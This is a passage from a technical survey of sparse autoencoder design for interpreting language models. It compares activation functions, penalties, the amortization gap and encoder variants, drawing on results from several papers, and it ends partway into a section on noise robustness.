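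A more serious gap is that all the theorems require any two atoms to be linearly independent, which excludes the pairs d and −d that nonnegative codes may need. For example, with inputs 2d and −3d, two atoms and k = 1, nonnegative codes can reconstruct both inputs only if the atoms point along d and −d. With signed codes, one atom along d reconstructs both inputs and the other atom can be anything. Nonnegativity therefore makes the dictionary unique in a case that the signed theorems don't cover.

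With k = 2, the codes are no longer unique unless a penalty prevents both latents in the pair from being active at once. A uniqueness theorem for SAEs would therefore have to cover nonnegative codes with a penalty, more atoms than dimensions, and possibly opposite pairs. Nonnegativity alone makes the codes unique only under the restrictive half-space condition discussed under plain ReLU.

### Setting the number of active latents wrongly

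The k-sparse theorems also assume that k is correct. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested what happens when k is wrong, using inputs generated from known features. Their small data set has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each is active 40% of the time, so two are active on average. One feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four.

A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five features. A second SAE started at the correct solution with an average of 1.8, but training moved it away from that solution, and the atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of the shared feature. When the correlation was −0.4, the added component was negative, and when there was no correlation, no component was added. The mixing grew as the average fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the atoms hardly resembled the features.

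A larger data set has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 active features. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered the features. With only 5, every atom was a mixture of features. These mixtures gave a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so they were a better solution to the training problem.

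The paper concludes that ranking SAEs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity can favour the wrong dictionary. Its example supports this when the limit on active latents is below the true number of active features. The comparison would be fair if the aim were only to compress the data.

They also prove that with orthogonal features and too low a limit, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum. The proof assumes a TopK SAE without biases whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. Suppose latent i is active, and feature j is present but excluded by the limit. Let m_i and m_j be the strengths of the two features. Tilting atom i towards feature j by a small amount ε lets latent i reconstruct part of what is missing. The expected squared error then changes at the rate

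−2 P(A) E[m_i m_j | A],

where A is the event that this situation occurs. Strengths are positive, so the rate is always negative, and tilting towards the excluded feature always helps.

This theorem does not account for the signs in the experiment, because it predicts a positive component even for features that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the expectation changes sign for negatively correlated features, but a product of positive strengths can't be negative.

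A more likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the trained SAEs have and the theorem leaves out. If the excluded part of a feature averages 0.1 over all inputs, the bias can add that amount to every reconstruction. If the excluded part also averages 0.1 when latent i is active, atom i has nothing left to correct. If it averages 0.15 on those inputs, a positive component along the feature helps, and if it averages 0.05, a negative one does. BatchTopK fits this explanation well because it uses nearly the same cutoff for every input, so whether it excludes a weak feature hardly depends on which other features are present, unless the features are correlated.

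With k = 1, the best atoms are frequent combinations of features, whatever concepts produced them, as the simplest case in the proof shows. It has two orthogonal features of strength 1. The first occurs alone with probability 0.4, both occur together with probability 0.4, and otherwise the input is zero. A limit of one active latent is too low for inputs that contain both features, so the correct atoms give an expected squared error of 0.4. Replacing the first atom with a mixture of the two features reduces the error to 0.154. A dictionary with one atom along the first feature and the other along the sum of the two reduces it to zero, because each kind of nonzero input then has its own atom.

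When the limit was too high, at 18 active latents in the larger data set, the SAE also learned mixtures, but many of its atoms were still correct. The true dictionary can reconstruct every input at this limit, because the extra latents can be zero. But the loss has no term that distinguishes it from another dictionary with the same error, so the limit does not determine which one is learned. The same was true of k = 2 in the quadrant.

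This asymmetry appears in training. The SAE still recovered the features when the researchers lowered the average from 20 to 11, but many atoms remained wrong at the end when they raised it from 2 to 11.

JumpReLU SAEs trained on this data, with a penalty that approximates the number of active latents, averaged close to 11 active latents over a wide range of penalty weights. This may be because the ℓ0 problem, for orthogonal features, keeps a feature of strength m whenever ½m² > λ, so every λ small enough to keep nearly all the features gives nearly the same codes. A penalty weight therefore only has to fall within a range, whereas a limit on active latents has to match the number of features present.

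Language models have no known list of features to compare with. As a substitute, the researchers used the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms, since atoms containing the same foreign feature should become more similar to each other. In their synthetic data, this average was lowest at the correct number. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens each, for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

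In both models the similarity rose sharply when the average fell below about 200 active latents. Probes that predict labels from a few latents also performed best near 200, across more than 100 tasks. Most public SAEs with an available average have fewer than 100 active latents. For Gemma, however, the similarity is almost flat over a wide range above 200, so it is useful for detecting a limit that is too low but hardly for choosing the right one. Using it also requires assuming that the true features are close to orthogonal and that one average suits all of them. At an average of 750 in another layer of Gemma, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which suggests that a single cutoff can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

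## What a single encoder step leaves out

One encoder step solves the sparse coding problem exactly if the atoms are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and zero inner product with every other. In that case DᵀD is the identity, and expanding the square gives

½‖x − b − Dz‖² = ½‖z − Dᵀ(x − b)‖² + a term without z.

Apart from the last term, this is the squared distance in a proximal problem with u = Dᵀ(x − b). A tied encoder, with W = D and b_e = −Dᵀb, therefore returns the best code under any penalty, convex or not. If the atoms are orthogonal but differ in length, the error is still a sum over coordinates, but the step size for latent i is 1/‖d_i‖².

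An overcomplete dictionary cannot be orthonormal, because n dimensions have room for only n such atoms. If x − b = Dz and the atoms have length 1, the overlap of atom i with the input is

d_iᵀ(x − b) = z_i + Σ (d_iᵀd_j) z_j, summed over j ≠ i.

Other active latents add interference to each latent's overlap with the input. When this interference is small, one step can still find the right support. Suppose k latents are active with strength 1 and no two atoms have an inner product larger than c in absolute value. Active latents then have overlaps of at least 1 − (k − 1)c and inactive ones at most kc, so a threshold can separate them if (2k − 1)c < 1.

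For k = 32, c has to be below 0.016. But for m unit atoms in n dimensions, the root mean square of the pairwise inner products is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), which is 0.035 for 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, so the guarantee cannot hold for any dictionary of that size. On a typical input the interference partly cancels, so one step may do better than in the worst case.

### The length of the step

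A proximal gradient step replaces the reconstruction error with a quadratic of curvature 1/μ. Let L be the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. If μ is at most 1/L, the quadratic is never below the true error, so the step cannot raise the objective. With 16 unit-norm atoms per dimension, this limit is at most 1/16, but the derivation of the SAE encoder uses μ = 1.

Shortening the step affects the two penalties differently. Write o_i = d_iᵀ(x − b) for the overlap. Starting from the empty code, the pre-activation is μo_i and the penalty weight is μλ. (*Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, a 2025 paper on learned versions of ISTA, writes the ℓ1 update with the same scaled threshold.) The ℓ1 penalty gives

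max(μo_i − μλ, 0) = μ · max(o_i − λ, 0),

so the threshold on the overlap is λ whatever the step size. The ℓ0 penalty keeps a latent if μo_i ≥ √(2μλ), or equivalently

o_i ≥ √(2λ/μ).

With λ = 0.5, a step of 1/16 raises this threshold from 1 to 4. Consider an input of strength 2 along a single unit atom. The ℓ0 objective is 0.5 with the atom and 2 without it, but the short step leaves the atom out. Repeating the step doesn't help, because it starts from the same empty code. The ℓ1 penalty doesn't have this problem, because its best code is empty exactly when no overlap exceeds λ, and one step of any length correctly determines whether the code should be empty.

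The step size also affects the penalty weight inferred from a trained JumpReLU SAE. If W = μD, a threshold of θ on the pre-activation corresponds to a weight of θ²/(2μ) in the sparse coding problem. For θ = 1 and μ = 1/16, this weight is 8, whereas the weight in the proximal problem that the activation solves is 0.5.

### One step on the five-atom dictionary

In the earlier five-atom example, two wide atoms add up to the input x = (0, 0, 1), and three near atoms also reconstruct it exactly, each with a coefficient of 0.355. A tied encoder with μ = 1 gives the near atoms pre-activations of 0.94 and the wide atoms 0.5. For this dictionary L is 3.15, so the guarantee requires a step of at most 0.318.

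The table lists the error ½‖x − x̂‖², which is 0.5 for the empty code. The JumpReLU threshold lies between the two overlaps. For the shorter step, it shrinks in proportion to the step size so the same latents stay active.

| Tied encoder | Active latents | Error at μ = 1 | Error at μ = 0.318 | Lowest error with these latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | all five | 2.31 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | three near | 1.36 | 0.013 | 0 |
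| TopK, k = 2 | two near | 0.345 | 0.102 | 0.016 |

With μ = 1, the JumpReLU reconstruction is 2.65 times as long as x, so its error is larger than that of a zero reconstruction. Each of the three near latents has the value 0.94, which would be right if the other two were off, but a coordinate-wise activation computes each value without using the others. TopK selects two of the near atoms and misses the pair that reconstructs x exactly, because that pair's overlaps with x rank fourth and fifth.

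A shorter step reduces the overshoot but doesn't correct the selection. Whether more steps correct the selection depends on the penalty. Under the ℓ1 penalty with λ = 0.05, the first short step brings the objective to 0.059, compared with 0.052 for the best code. But it activates all five latents, and the two wide ones don't turn off until the 24th step.

Under the ℓ0 penalty with the same λ, repeated short steps settle on the three near atoms, with an objective of 0.150, although the wide pair would give a lower one of 0.100. TopK also keeps its first two atoms, and its error falls only to 0.016. Both solutions are local minima, which further steps of the same kind cannot leave.

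### What learned encoder weights can repair

SAEs leave W untied from D, which can remove a lot of interference. The two wide atoms have an inner product of −0.5, so on the input 2p_1 + p_2, a tied encoder gives p_2 an overlap of 0 and misses it. Encoder directions of (0.577, 0, 1) and (−0.577, 0, 1) recover the coefficients 2 and 1 exactly, because each has zero inner product with the other latent's atom. Such directions exist whenever the atoms are linearly independent.

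The interference returns on the near atoms. On q_1, these encoder directions give the wide latents values of 1.11 and 0.77, although neither wide atom is present. Adjusting the weights cannot prevent this on all three near atoms, because the three atoms sum to a multiple of x. Without a bias, any weights that give a wide latent the value 1 on x also give it an average value of 0.94 on the near atoms.

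O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved this limitation in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions and codes may have two or more active latents, no encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU can recover every code, even when sparse recovery is possible in principle.

A short version of their rank argument also covers JumpReLU and TopK. Suppose the encoder returns the exact code for every choice of latent strengths on a support S. Since active latents keep their pre-activations, the block of WᵀD with rows and columns in S must be the identity. If every pair of latents is active together on some input, all of WᵀD must be the identity, which has rank m. This is impossible when m > n, because WᵀD has rank at most n.

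The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code, not the size of errors on real data. O'Neill and his coauthors acknowledge that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that a one-layer encoder close to the true dictionary recovers most random codes.

The rank of WᵀD sets a lower limit on average interference. If each latent responds with strength 1 to its own atom, the other entries of WᵀD have a root mean square of at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), the same bound as for the tied encoder. With 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, 31 other active latents of strength 1 would add an error of about 0.19 to each pre-activation, if their contributions behave like independent errors with mean zero. Training can shift interference towards pairs of latents that rarely occur together, but it cannot reduce the root mean square below this bound.

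Overlap causes a further problem even when there are fewer atoms than dimensions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) considers features that are either on or off, with Gaussian noise added to the input. If a feature's atom is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other atom, no function of a single projection of x gives the exact probability that the feature is on.

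With two atoms the reason is easy to see. The log-odds that feature 1 is on have the gradient

d_1 + (p_on − p_off) d_2,

where p_on and p_off are the probabilities of feature 2 given the input and given that feature 1 is on or off. When the input leaves no doubt about feature 2, the difference is close to zero and only d_1 matters. When feature 2 is uncertain, the gradient tilts because the two features are competing explanations. A function of one fixed projection always has its gradient along the same line.

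This result allows any scalar activation function, so it applies to ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It does not cover TopK, which selects by comparing all pre-activations. The result's target is a probability rather than the minimizer of a penalized objective, so it supports the proximal critique only by analogy.

### The amortization gap

An SAE uses one trained encoder for all inputs instead of solving a new optimization problem for each. This is amortized inference, and the amortization gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than the optimal ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each input.

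If the loss contains the same penalty as the sparse coding problem, one can write the gap directly into the training objective. For any dictionary,

training loss = lowest possible loss with optimal codes + amortization gap.

Training minimizes the combined loss from the dictionary and the encoder, so it can produce a dictionary with worse optimal codes if a one-step encoder gets closer to those codes. The decoder also adapts to the encoder's errors. For fixed codes, the best decoder is a least-squares fit to the inputs. Budd and colleagues use this in a training method that alternates between updating the encoder and solving for the decoder.

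O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 sources in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and optimizing each code separately scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, optimizing the codes of a trained SAE gave almost no advantage. Sparse coding, which also optimized the codes during training, scored over 10% higher than the others.

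That last comparison probably overstates the effect of the encoder, because the true codes took both signs. A ReLU encoder with one latent per source cannot output negative values, but the sparse coding objective had no sign constraint. The hidden-layer encoder also ended in a ReLU, so its advantage over the SAE encoder is better evidence of that effect.

They also trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents:

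| Encoder | Normalized squared error | Active latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| 100 optimization steps per batch | 0.070 | about 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a written explanation of it. The hidden-layer encoder was better on all three measures. The result for the 100-step method is harder to judge, because its codes were much sparser and the researchers had not optimized the method for this scale. They did not test JumpReLU or TopK SAEs.

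In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the encoder and the dictionary more carefully, using synthetic data with nonnegative codes. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit SAEs and tested them on combinations of latents absent from the training data. They then froze each dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA.

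Running FISTA with the learned dictionary barely improved recovery, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations for up to 10,000 latents. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the dictionary, not inference.

The conclusion holds for a trained SAE, but the one-step encoder may still have caused flaws in the dictionary during training. With 100 latents in 47 dimensions, a method that used FISTA during dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.98 from 1,000 examples, while SAEs didn't match it however much data they had. A natural explanation is that errors in the SAE's codes made its decoder learn worse atoms. At 5,000 latents the FISTA method also learned poor atoms, so better inference is not enough at larger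 scales.

On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the difference was small. Classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy when trained on codes from the FISTA method, 94.6% on codes from a TopK SAE, and 95.6% on the activations themselves. The benchmark doesn't test unfamiliar combinations, where the gap on synthetic data was most serious.

### Encoders with more steps

Matching pursuit is a greedy algorithm that selects the atom with the largest overlap with the input, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces the MP-SAE, an SAE whose encoder runs a fixed number of these steps. As *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, the remainder after each step is orthogonal to the atom just selected, so the same content doesn't activate several latents at full strength.

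On the five-atom example, matching pursuit first selects q_1 with a coefficient of 0.94. The overlaps of the other two near atoms then fall from 0.94 to 0.16, because q_1 accounts for most of x. The second step selects p_2 with a coefficient of 0.30, and the error is 0.014, compared with 0.345 for the tied TopK encoder at μ = 1. But matching pursuit does not revise its first selection, so two steps cannot find the exact pair.

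BeFOND, a model by Vafaii and colleagues, has no separate encoder. It updates the probability that each latent is on over several rounds. During these rounds, an active latent reduces the input to other latents with similar atoms. On synthetic data, removing this interaction made the learned dictionary worse, and the decline was larger when features overlapped more.

BeFOND was also trained on Gemma-2-2B activations with 524,288 latents and 50 million tokens. A classifier using BeFOND's single best latent averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a nested version of BatchTopK. On a test of changing one attribute of a concept without affecting others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748.

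Iterative inference alone cannot explain these gains. A baseline that also inferred its codes iteratively, but trained its decoder with a standard optimizer, scored 75.1% and 0.685, below the one-step SAEs on both tests. BeFOND also has a different learning rule, designed to learn rare features faster. Vafaii and colleagues describe earlier results with iterative inference on language models as mixed, and their own method needs more computation than a one-step encoder.

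### A learned activation for the same single step

Another way to improve the codes is to keep the single step and change the activation function. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replace the activation function with a ratio of two polynomials followed by a ReLU. All latents share one curve, which adds only 20 parameters to the SAE. They start from a trained SAE, fit the curve to its activation function, and then fine-tune everything while holding the average number of active latents fixed.

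As a control, they repeated the fine-tuning with the curve frozen. For SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160m, the squared errors, multiplied by 100, were:

| Original activation | Original SAE | Fine-tuned, frozen curve | Fine-tuned, learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (about 122 active) | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU (about 155 active) | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK (about 160 active) | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

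The ReLU row helps separate the effect of the activation function from that of the loss. Fine-tuning replaced the ℓ1 penalty with a target for the number of active latents, but this removed little of the error when the ReLU was frozen. Most of the gain came from the new activation curve, which developed a smooth jump near zero and came to resemble JumpReLU. This suggests much of the ReLU SAE's disadvantage comes from using one bias for both the threshold and the value. However, fine-tuning used only about 4% of the original training data, so a ReLU SAE trained from scratch on the new loss might improve more.

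The learned curve's gains over JumpReLU and TopK are small but fairly consistent. Across 51 ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on Pythia-160m, the curve lowered the error of 47, left three unchanged and raised one slightly. JumpReLU is the exact proximal operator of the ℓ0 penalty, so any improvement over it must come from errors in the pre-activations.

If interference makes pre-activations of a certain size too high on average, a curve that lowers them reduces the error. In the five-atom example, a curve that maps 0.94 to 0.355 would make the three near atoms reconstruct x exactly. But it couldn't select only two of the three, because their pre-activations are equal and it would give them all the same value.

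Yin and colleagues prove an advantage over JumpReLU, assuming that such systematic errors persist after rescaling. Their formula allows the curve to decrease, whereas the proximal operator of any penalty must be nondecreasing, by Gribonval and Nikolova's theorem. The best activation for an imperfect encoder may therefore not be the proximal operator of any penalty. The experiments mainly measured reconstruction. In a small check, a ReLU SAE had practically the same classification accuracy before and after the change (93.69% and 93.71%).

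### Three places for a penalty

A sparsity penalty can determine the shape of the activation function, appear in the training loss, or define the ideal problem for a solver. An SAE aligns all three if its activation and loss use the same penalty as that problem, with the same weight.

| SAE | Penalty behind the activation | Sparsity term in the loss | Same penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ℓ1, with weights set by the biases | ℓ1, one weight | same form, weights can differ |
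| JumpReLU | ℓ0, with weights set by the thresholds | ℓ0, one weight | same form, weights can differ |
| JumpReLU with a target count | ℓ0, with weights set by the thresholds | squared deviation from the target | no |
| Gated | ℓ0, with weights set by the thresholds | ℓ1 on the gates | no |
| TopK | limit of k per input | none needed | yes |
| BatchTopK during training | shared limit per batch | none needed | yes |
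| Rational | learned curve, possibly no penalty | target for the average count | no |

TopK and BatchTopK align the three automatically, but BatchTopK loses this alignment when a fixed threshold replaces the shared limit after training. For ReLU and JumpReLU, alignment depends on the learned biases and thresholds.

Codes can be suboptimal even when the penalties are aligned. The tied TopK encoder on the five atoms has the right constraint in all three places but still selects the wrong pair. Conversely, a Gated SAE can reconstruct better than a ReLU SAE even though the Gated SAE's loss and activation correspond to different penalties.

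These limits are mostly consistent with the account Zhu and colleagues give. They offer the correspondence as a framework for designing SAEs, do not claim that one step finds the best code, and leave encoders with several steps to future work. Their lemma about the activation functions holds however poor the pre-activations are.

The argument for replacing the tied weights with learned ones is weaker. Learned weights can approximate the sparse coding solution more accurately on the training data, but the derivation doesn't bound the remaining error. The training loss doesn't measure that error separately either, because it also falls when the dictionary changes to suit the encoder.

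## Experiments that compare the activation functions

A clean test of a penalty would change only the penalty. Experiments with trained SAEs can't quite do this, because training with a different activation function produces a different encoder and dictionary, and often uses a different loss. These experiments are most informative about the penalties when the data have a known structure, or when researchers change one part of a trained SAE and keep the rest.

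### Clusters in the plane

Hindupur and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on artificial data that violate the assumptions they had inferred from the receptive fields. One data set has six round Gaussian clusters in the plane, each standing for a concept. The centres are 60° apart and lie alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from all the others, but not an inner cluster, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones.

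The F1 score here measures how well a latent detects a cluster. It combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that fall in the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster on which the latent is active). ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on the outer cluster tested but stayed below 0.5 on the inner one.

F1 is 0.5 because a half-plane through the origin that faces an inner cluster also contains its two outer neighbours, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. Tilting and shifting the boundary can exclude one neighbour, which would raise F1 to about 0.67. No half-plane does better, because every one that contains the inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster.

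This failure comes from applying a coordinate-wise activation after a single encoder step, not from the ℓ1 and ℓ0 penalties. Suppose a dictionary has one unit atom pointing at each cluster, and λ = 0.5. A tied one-step encoder gives the inner cluster's latent an overlap of 1 at its own centre and 1.5 at the centres of both outer neighbours, so the latent is active on all three. The exact ℓ1 code for the same dictionary almost never activates the inner latent on a neighbouring cluster, because once the neighbour's own atom accounts for most of the input, the remainder overlaps too little with the inner atom. With the cluster width used in the experiment, the inner latent would be active on only about 2.6% of each neighbouring cluster, which gives an F1 score of about 0.97. The ℓ0 penalty with λ = 0.1 would separate the clusters almost perfectly.

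TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, although its best latent captured the outer one quite well. The choice of k may have disadvantaged it. The researchers tried values from 4 to 64, but two active latents are enough to reconstruct any point in the plane, and one is enough to identify its cluster. Even with k = 4, several latents have to share each input.

### SpaDE and the probability simplex

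Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder (SpaDE), which scored 1 on both clusters. It compares the input with a learned prototype w_i for each latent and computes

z = the projection of v onto the probability simplex, with v_i = −κ‖x − w_i‖².

The simplex is the set of nonnegative codes whose entries sum to 1, and κ > 0 is a learned scale. The projection, called sparsemax, has the form

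z_i = max(v_i − τ, 0),

where τ takes whatever value makes the entries sum to 1. SpaDE's activation is thus a shifted ReLU with a separate ℓ1 weight for each input, much as TopK is a JumpReLU with a separate threshold for each input. The number of active latents can vary. For the vector (3, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8), τ is 2 and the output is (1, 0, 0, 0). Dividing the vector by 4 lowers τ to 0.05 and gives (0.7, 0.25, 0.05, 0).

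The researchers credit SpaDE's flexibility partly to its use of distances in place of a linear map. The distances are less of a departure than they seem, however. Expanding the square gives

v_i = κ(2w_iᵀx − ‖w_i‖²) − κ‖x‖².

The last term is the same for every latent, and adding a constant to all entries doesn't change a projection onto the simplex. SpaDE therefore has an ordinary linear encoder whose biases depend on the lengths of the prototypes. It differs from ReLU and JumpReLU in that its latents compete with each other.

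The clusters show how competition helps. With a prototype at each centre, κ = 1 and the common term dropped, an inner cluster's latent has the value 1 at its own centre and 2 at a neighbouring outer centre. A fixed threshold that keeps this latent on at its own centre therefore also keeps it on at the outer one. With competition, the outer cluster's latent has the value 9 at the outer centre, so τ is 8 there and the inner latent is off. TopK with k = 1 and the same biases would also pick the right latent at both centres.

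Because the constraint makes the code sum to 1, each reconstruction is b plus a weighted average of the atoms, and a single coefficient can no longer grow with the strength of a concept. Every code also has the same ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ1 penalty in the loss would have no effect. SpaDE instead penalizes Σ z_i‖x − w_i‖², which pulls prototypes towards the inputs that activate them. This resembles clustering and suits mutually exclusive concepts, the only kind in these experiments. The researchers note that overlapping concepts could behave differently, and that strong sparsity can split one concept among several overly specialized latents.

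### Clusters of different dimension

The second artificial data set tests the effect of TopK's fixed limit on active latents. It has five Gaussian clusters in 128 dimensions. The clusters vary along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions but have the same total variance. Each SAE had 512 latents. TopK's squared error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For instance, the six-dimensional cluster required k = 8, the next value tested after 4.

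ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE activated more latents on clusters with more dimensions, and their errors stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings. One SpaDE model used almost exactly as many latents as each cluster has dimensions. These results support the claim that a uniform limit on active latents fits such data badly. A limit shared across a batch, as in BatchTopK, would also let the number of active latents vary, but the study did not include one.

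The rule that k must exceed the dimension does not follow from the limit itself. A dictionary could have a pair of opposite atoms for each of the 126 directions, which would use 252 of the 512 latents, plus one atom for each cluster's centre. In a Gaussian cluster, about 32% of the coordinates are more than one standard deviation from the mean, and they account for 80% of the variance. With this dictionary, the largest cluster would need about 41 active latents for an error of 20%, whereas the trained SAEs needed more than 126. Training evidently found dictionaries that used their latents much less efficiently.

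### A formal language and a vision model

To test more realistic activations, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar that resembles English. They trained SAEs with 256 latents on its 128-dimensional activations and treated the parts of speech as concepts. The parts of speech differ in dimension, and TopK needed a different k for each to bring the error below 5%. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had lower scores, which peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech. If anything, this comparison favours the other three SAEs, because the researchers reported the best results from a sweep for those SAEs but fixed SpaDE's penalty in advance.

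They also trained SAEs with 200 latents on DINOv2, a vision model, using images from ten object classes. SpaDE again had the highest F1 scores, reaching 1 for four classes, including the French horn and the gas pump. In every SAE, some latents were active together across classes, but in SpaDE this affected only certain pairs. The base version of DINOv2 has 768-dimensional activations, so these dictionaries have fewer atoms than dimensions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the overcomplete case, where nonnegativity and the penalty matter most.

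F1 scores for object classes also reflect an assumption about the right factorization, because they are highest when one latent covers a whole class. An SAE that represents dogs with separate latents for ears, eyes and snouts scores lower even if each latent is accurate. SpaDE did find some latents for object parts.

### Changing the activation after training

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with one activation and then encoded with another, which separates a penalty's effect on the dictionary from its effect on the codes. They found that a ReLU SAE trained with a weak ℓ1 penalty and then made sparser with TopK or JumpReLU was sometimes better than one trained with an ℓ1 penalty strong enough to give similar sparsity by itself.

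Shrinkage accounts for at least part of this. Suppose an input has overlaps of 3, 1.2 and 0.4 with three orthonormal atoms. An ℓ1 weight of 0.5 gives the code (2.5, 0.7, 0) and an error of 0.33. A weight of 0.1 gives (2.9, 1.1, 0.3), and keeping the two largest values leaves (2.9, 1.1, 0) with an error of 0.09. Both codes use the same two latents, but the second shrinks each by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

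A weak ℓ1 penalty can thus be adequate for training even though a strong one makes a poor encoder. During training, the weak penalty gives every active latent a gradient and favours sparse codes, without much distorting the values from which the decoder learns. Afterwards, a hard threshold removes the weak latents and leaves the strong ones unchanged. In proximal terms, the SAE learns its dictionary under a small ℓ1 penalty and then encodes under an ℓ0 penalty or a limit of k active latents. Thresholding is not guaranteed to help when atoms overlap, because the encoder learned the strong latents' values while the weak latents were also active.

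Another experiment kept each input's active latents and the decoder fixed and optimized only the active values. In ReLU SAEs the values rose on average, as the theory of shrinkage predicts, while in TopK SAEs they changed less and in no consistent direction. Reconstruction improved noticeably in both, which narrowed the gap between them but did not close it. The remaining gap must come from which latents are active or from the decoder atoms. Because optimizing the values also improved reconstruction in TopK SAEs, the TopK encoder does not find the best coefficients even for the latents it selects.

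TopK SAEs adapt closely to the k used in training. Raising k slightly after training still reduces the error, but larger increases make it substantially worse. This makes sense because the reconstruction loss doesn't depend on the values of latents below rank k, so nothing ensures that they would be useful. In ReLU SAEs, adding latents from largest to smallest keeps improving the reconstruction until all positive ones are in use. Gao and colleagues gave TopK the same property by adding an eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k, though this made reconstruction at k slightly worse.

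Replacing TopK with a fixed JumpReLU threshold after training gave the same error when the average number of active latents was below the training k, and a larger error when it was above. With the combined loss, the two encoders were nearly equivalent at every sparsity level. So a dictionary trained with a limit on active latents per input can also work with an ℓ0 penalty, as long as the threshold doesn't activate latents that received little training.

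### Comparisons on language models

In comparisons on GPT-2 Small with 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at equal sparsity and about as well as Gated SAEs. It also outperformed ProLU, an SAE that uses the JumpReLU activation but learns its thresholds with a different approximate gradient.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a different ranking with their own method of training the thresholds. They compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31, each with about 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU raised the model's prediction loss less than Gated SAEs did, and about as much as TopK or slightly less. Together, the two studies show that the ℓ0 penalty's proximal operator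 can perform worse than TopK or about as well, depending on how training estimates the gradient of the thresholds.

Gated SAEs also compute a JumpReLU, so the better result for JumpReLU SAEs suggests that ℓ0 is a better training penalty than ℓ1. But the Gated loss also has an extra reconstruction term, and the original version left about 40% of latents dead at layer 20.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, though these always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents. These latents tended to be harder to interpret. They plausibly appear because the ℓ0 penalty depends only on how often a latent is active, while the ℓ1 penalty also depends on how large its activations are, and so discourages latents that are both frequent and strong. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs may already be close to the best reconstruction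 possible without such latents. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage comes from these less interpretable latents.

Five people rated 405 latents from 81 of these SAEs, with similar results for all three types. An automated test on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs found only small differences in the averages. Neither test included a plain ReLU SAE. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, using explanations made of short token patterns. The explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall (the share of activations predicted) of those for ReLU latents, and at least 0.9 times the precision. This suggests that TopK latents have fewer stray weak activations, which is expected with a cutoff above zero.

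Small choices in the code can also produce differences between SAEs. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two implementations of the same objective, a TopK SAE with a squared penalty on its latents. The implementations still differed in their initial decoder weights and their treatment of the decoder's gradient, which changed the share of variance explained from 0.846 to 0.828. Retraining with another random seed typically changed it by about 0.001. A small but reproducible gap between two activation functions may therefore come from their implementations rather than their penalties.

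### Which latents survive noise

Baker and Li mainly studied the effects of random noise in the pre-activations. They encoded each token twice with independent noise and measured the overlap of the two supports (the number of latents in both divided by the number in either). Their SAEs had 2,048 latents and used activations from a one-layer language model. TopK and BatchTopK had a budget of 256 active latents per token, and JumpReLU averaged about 270 in the rows below.

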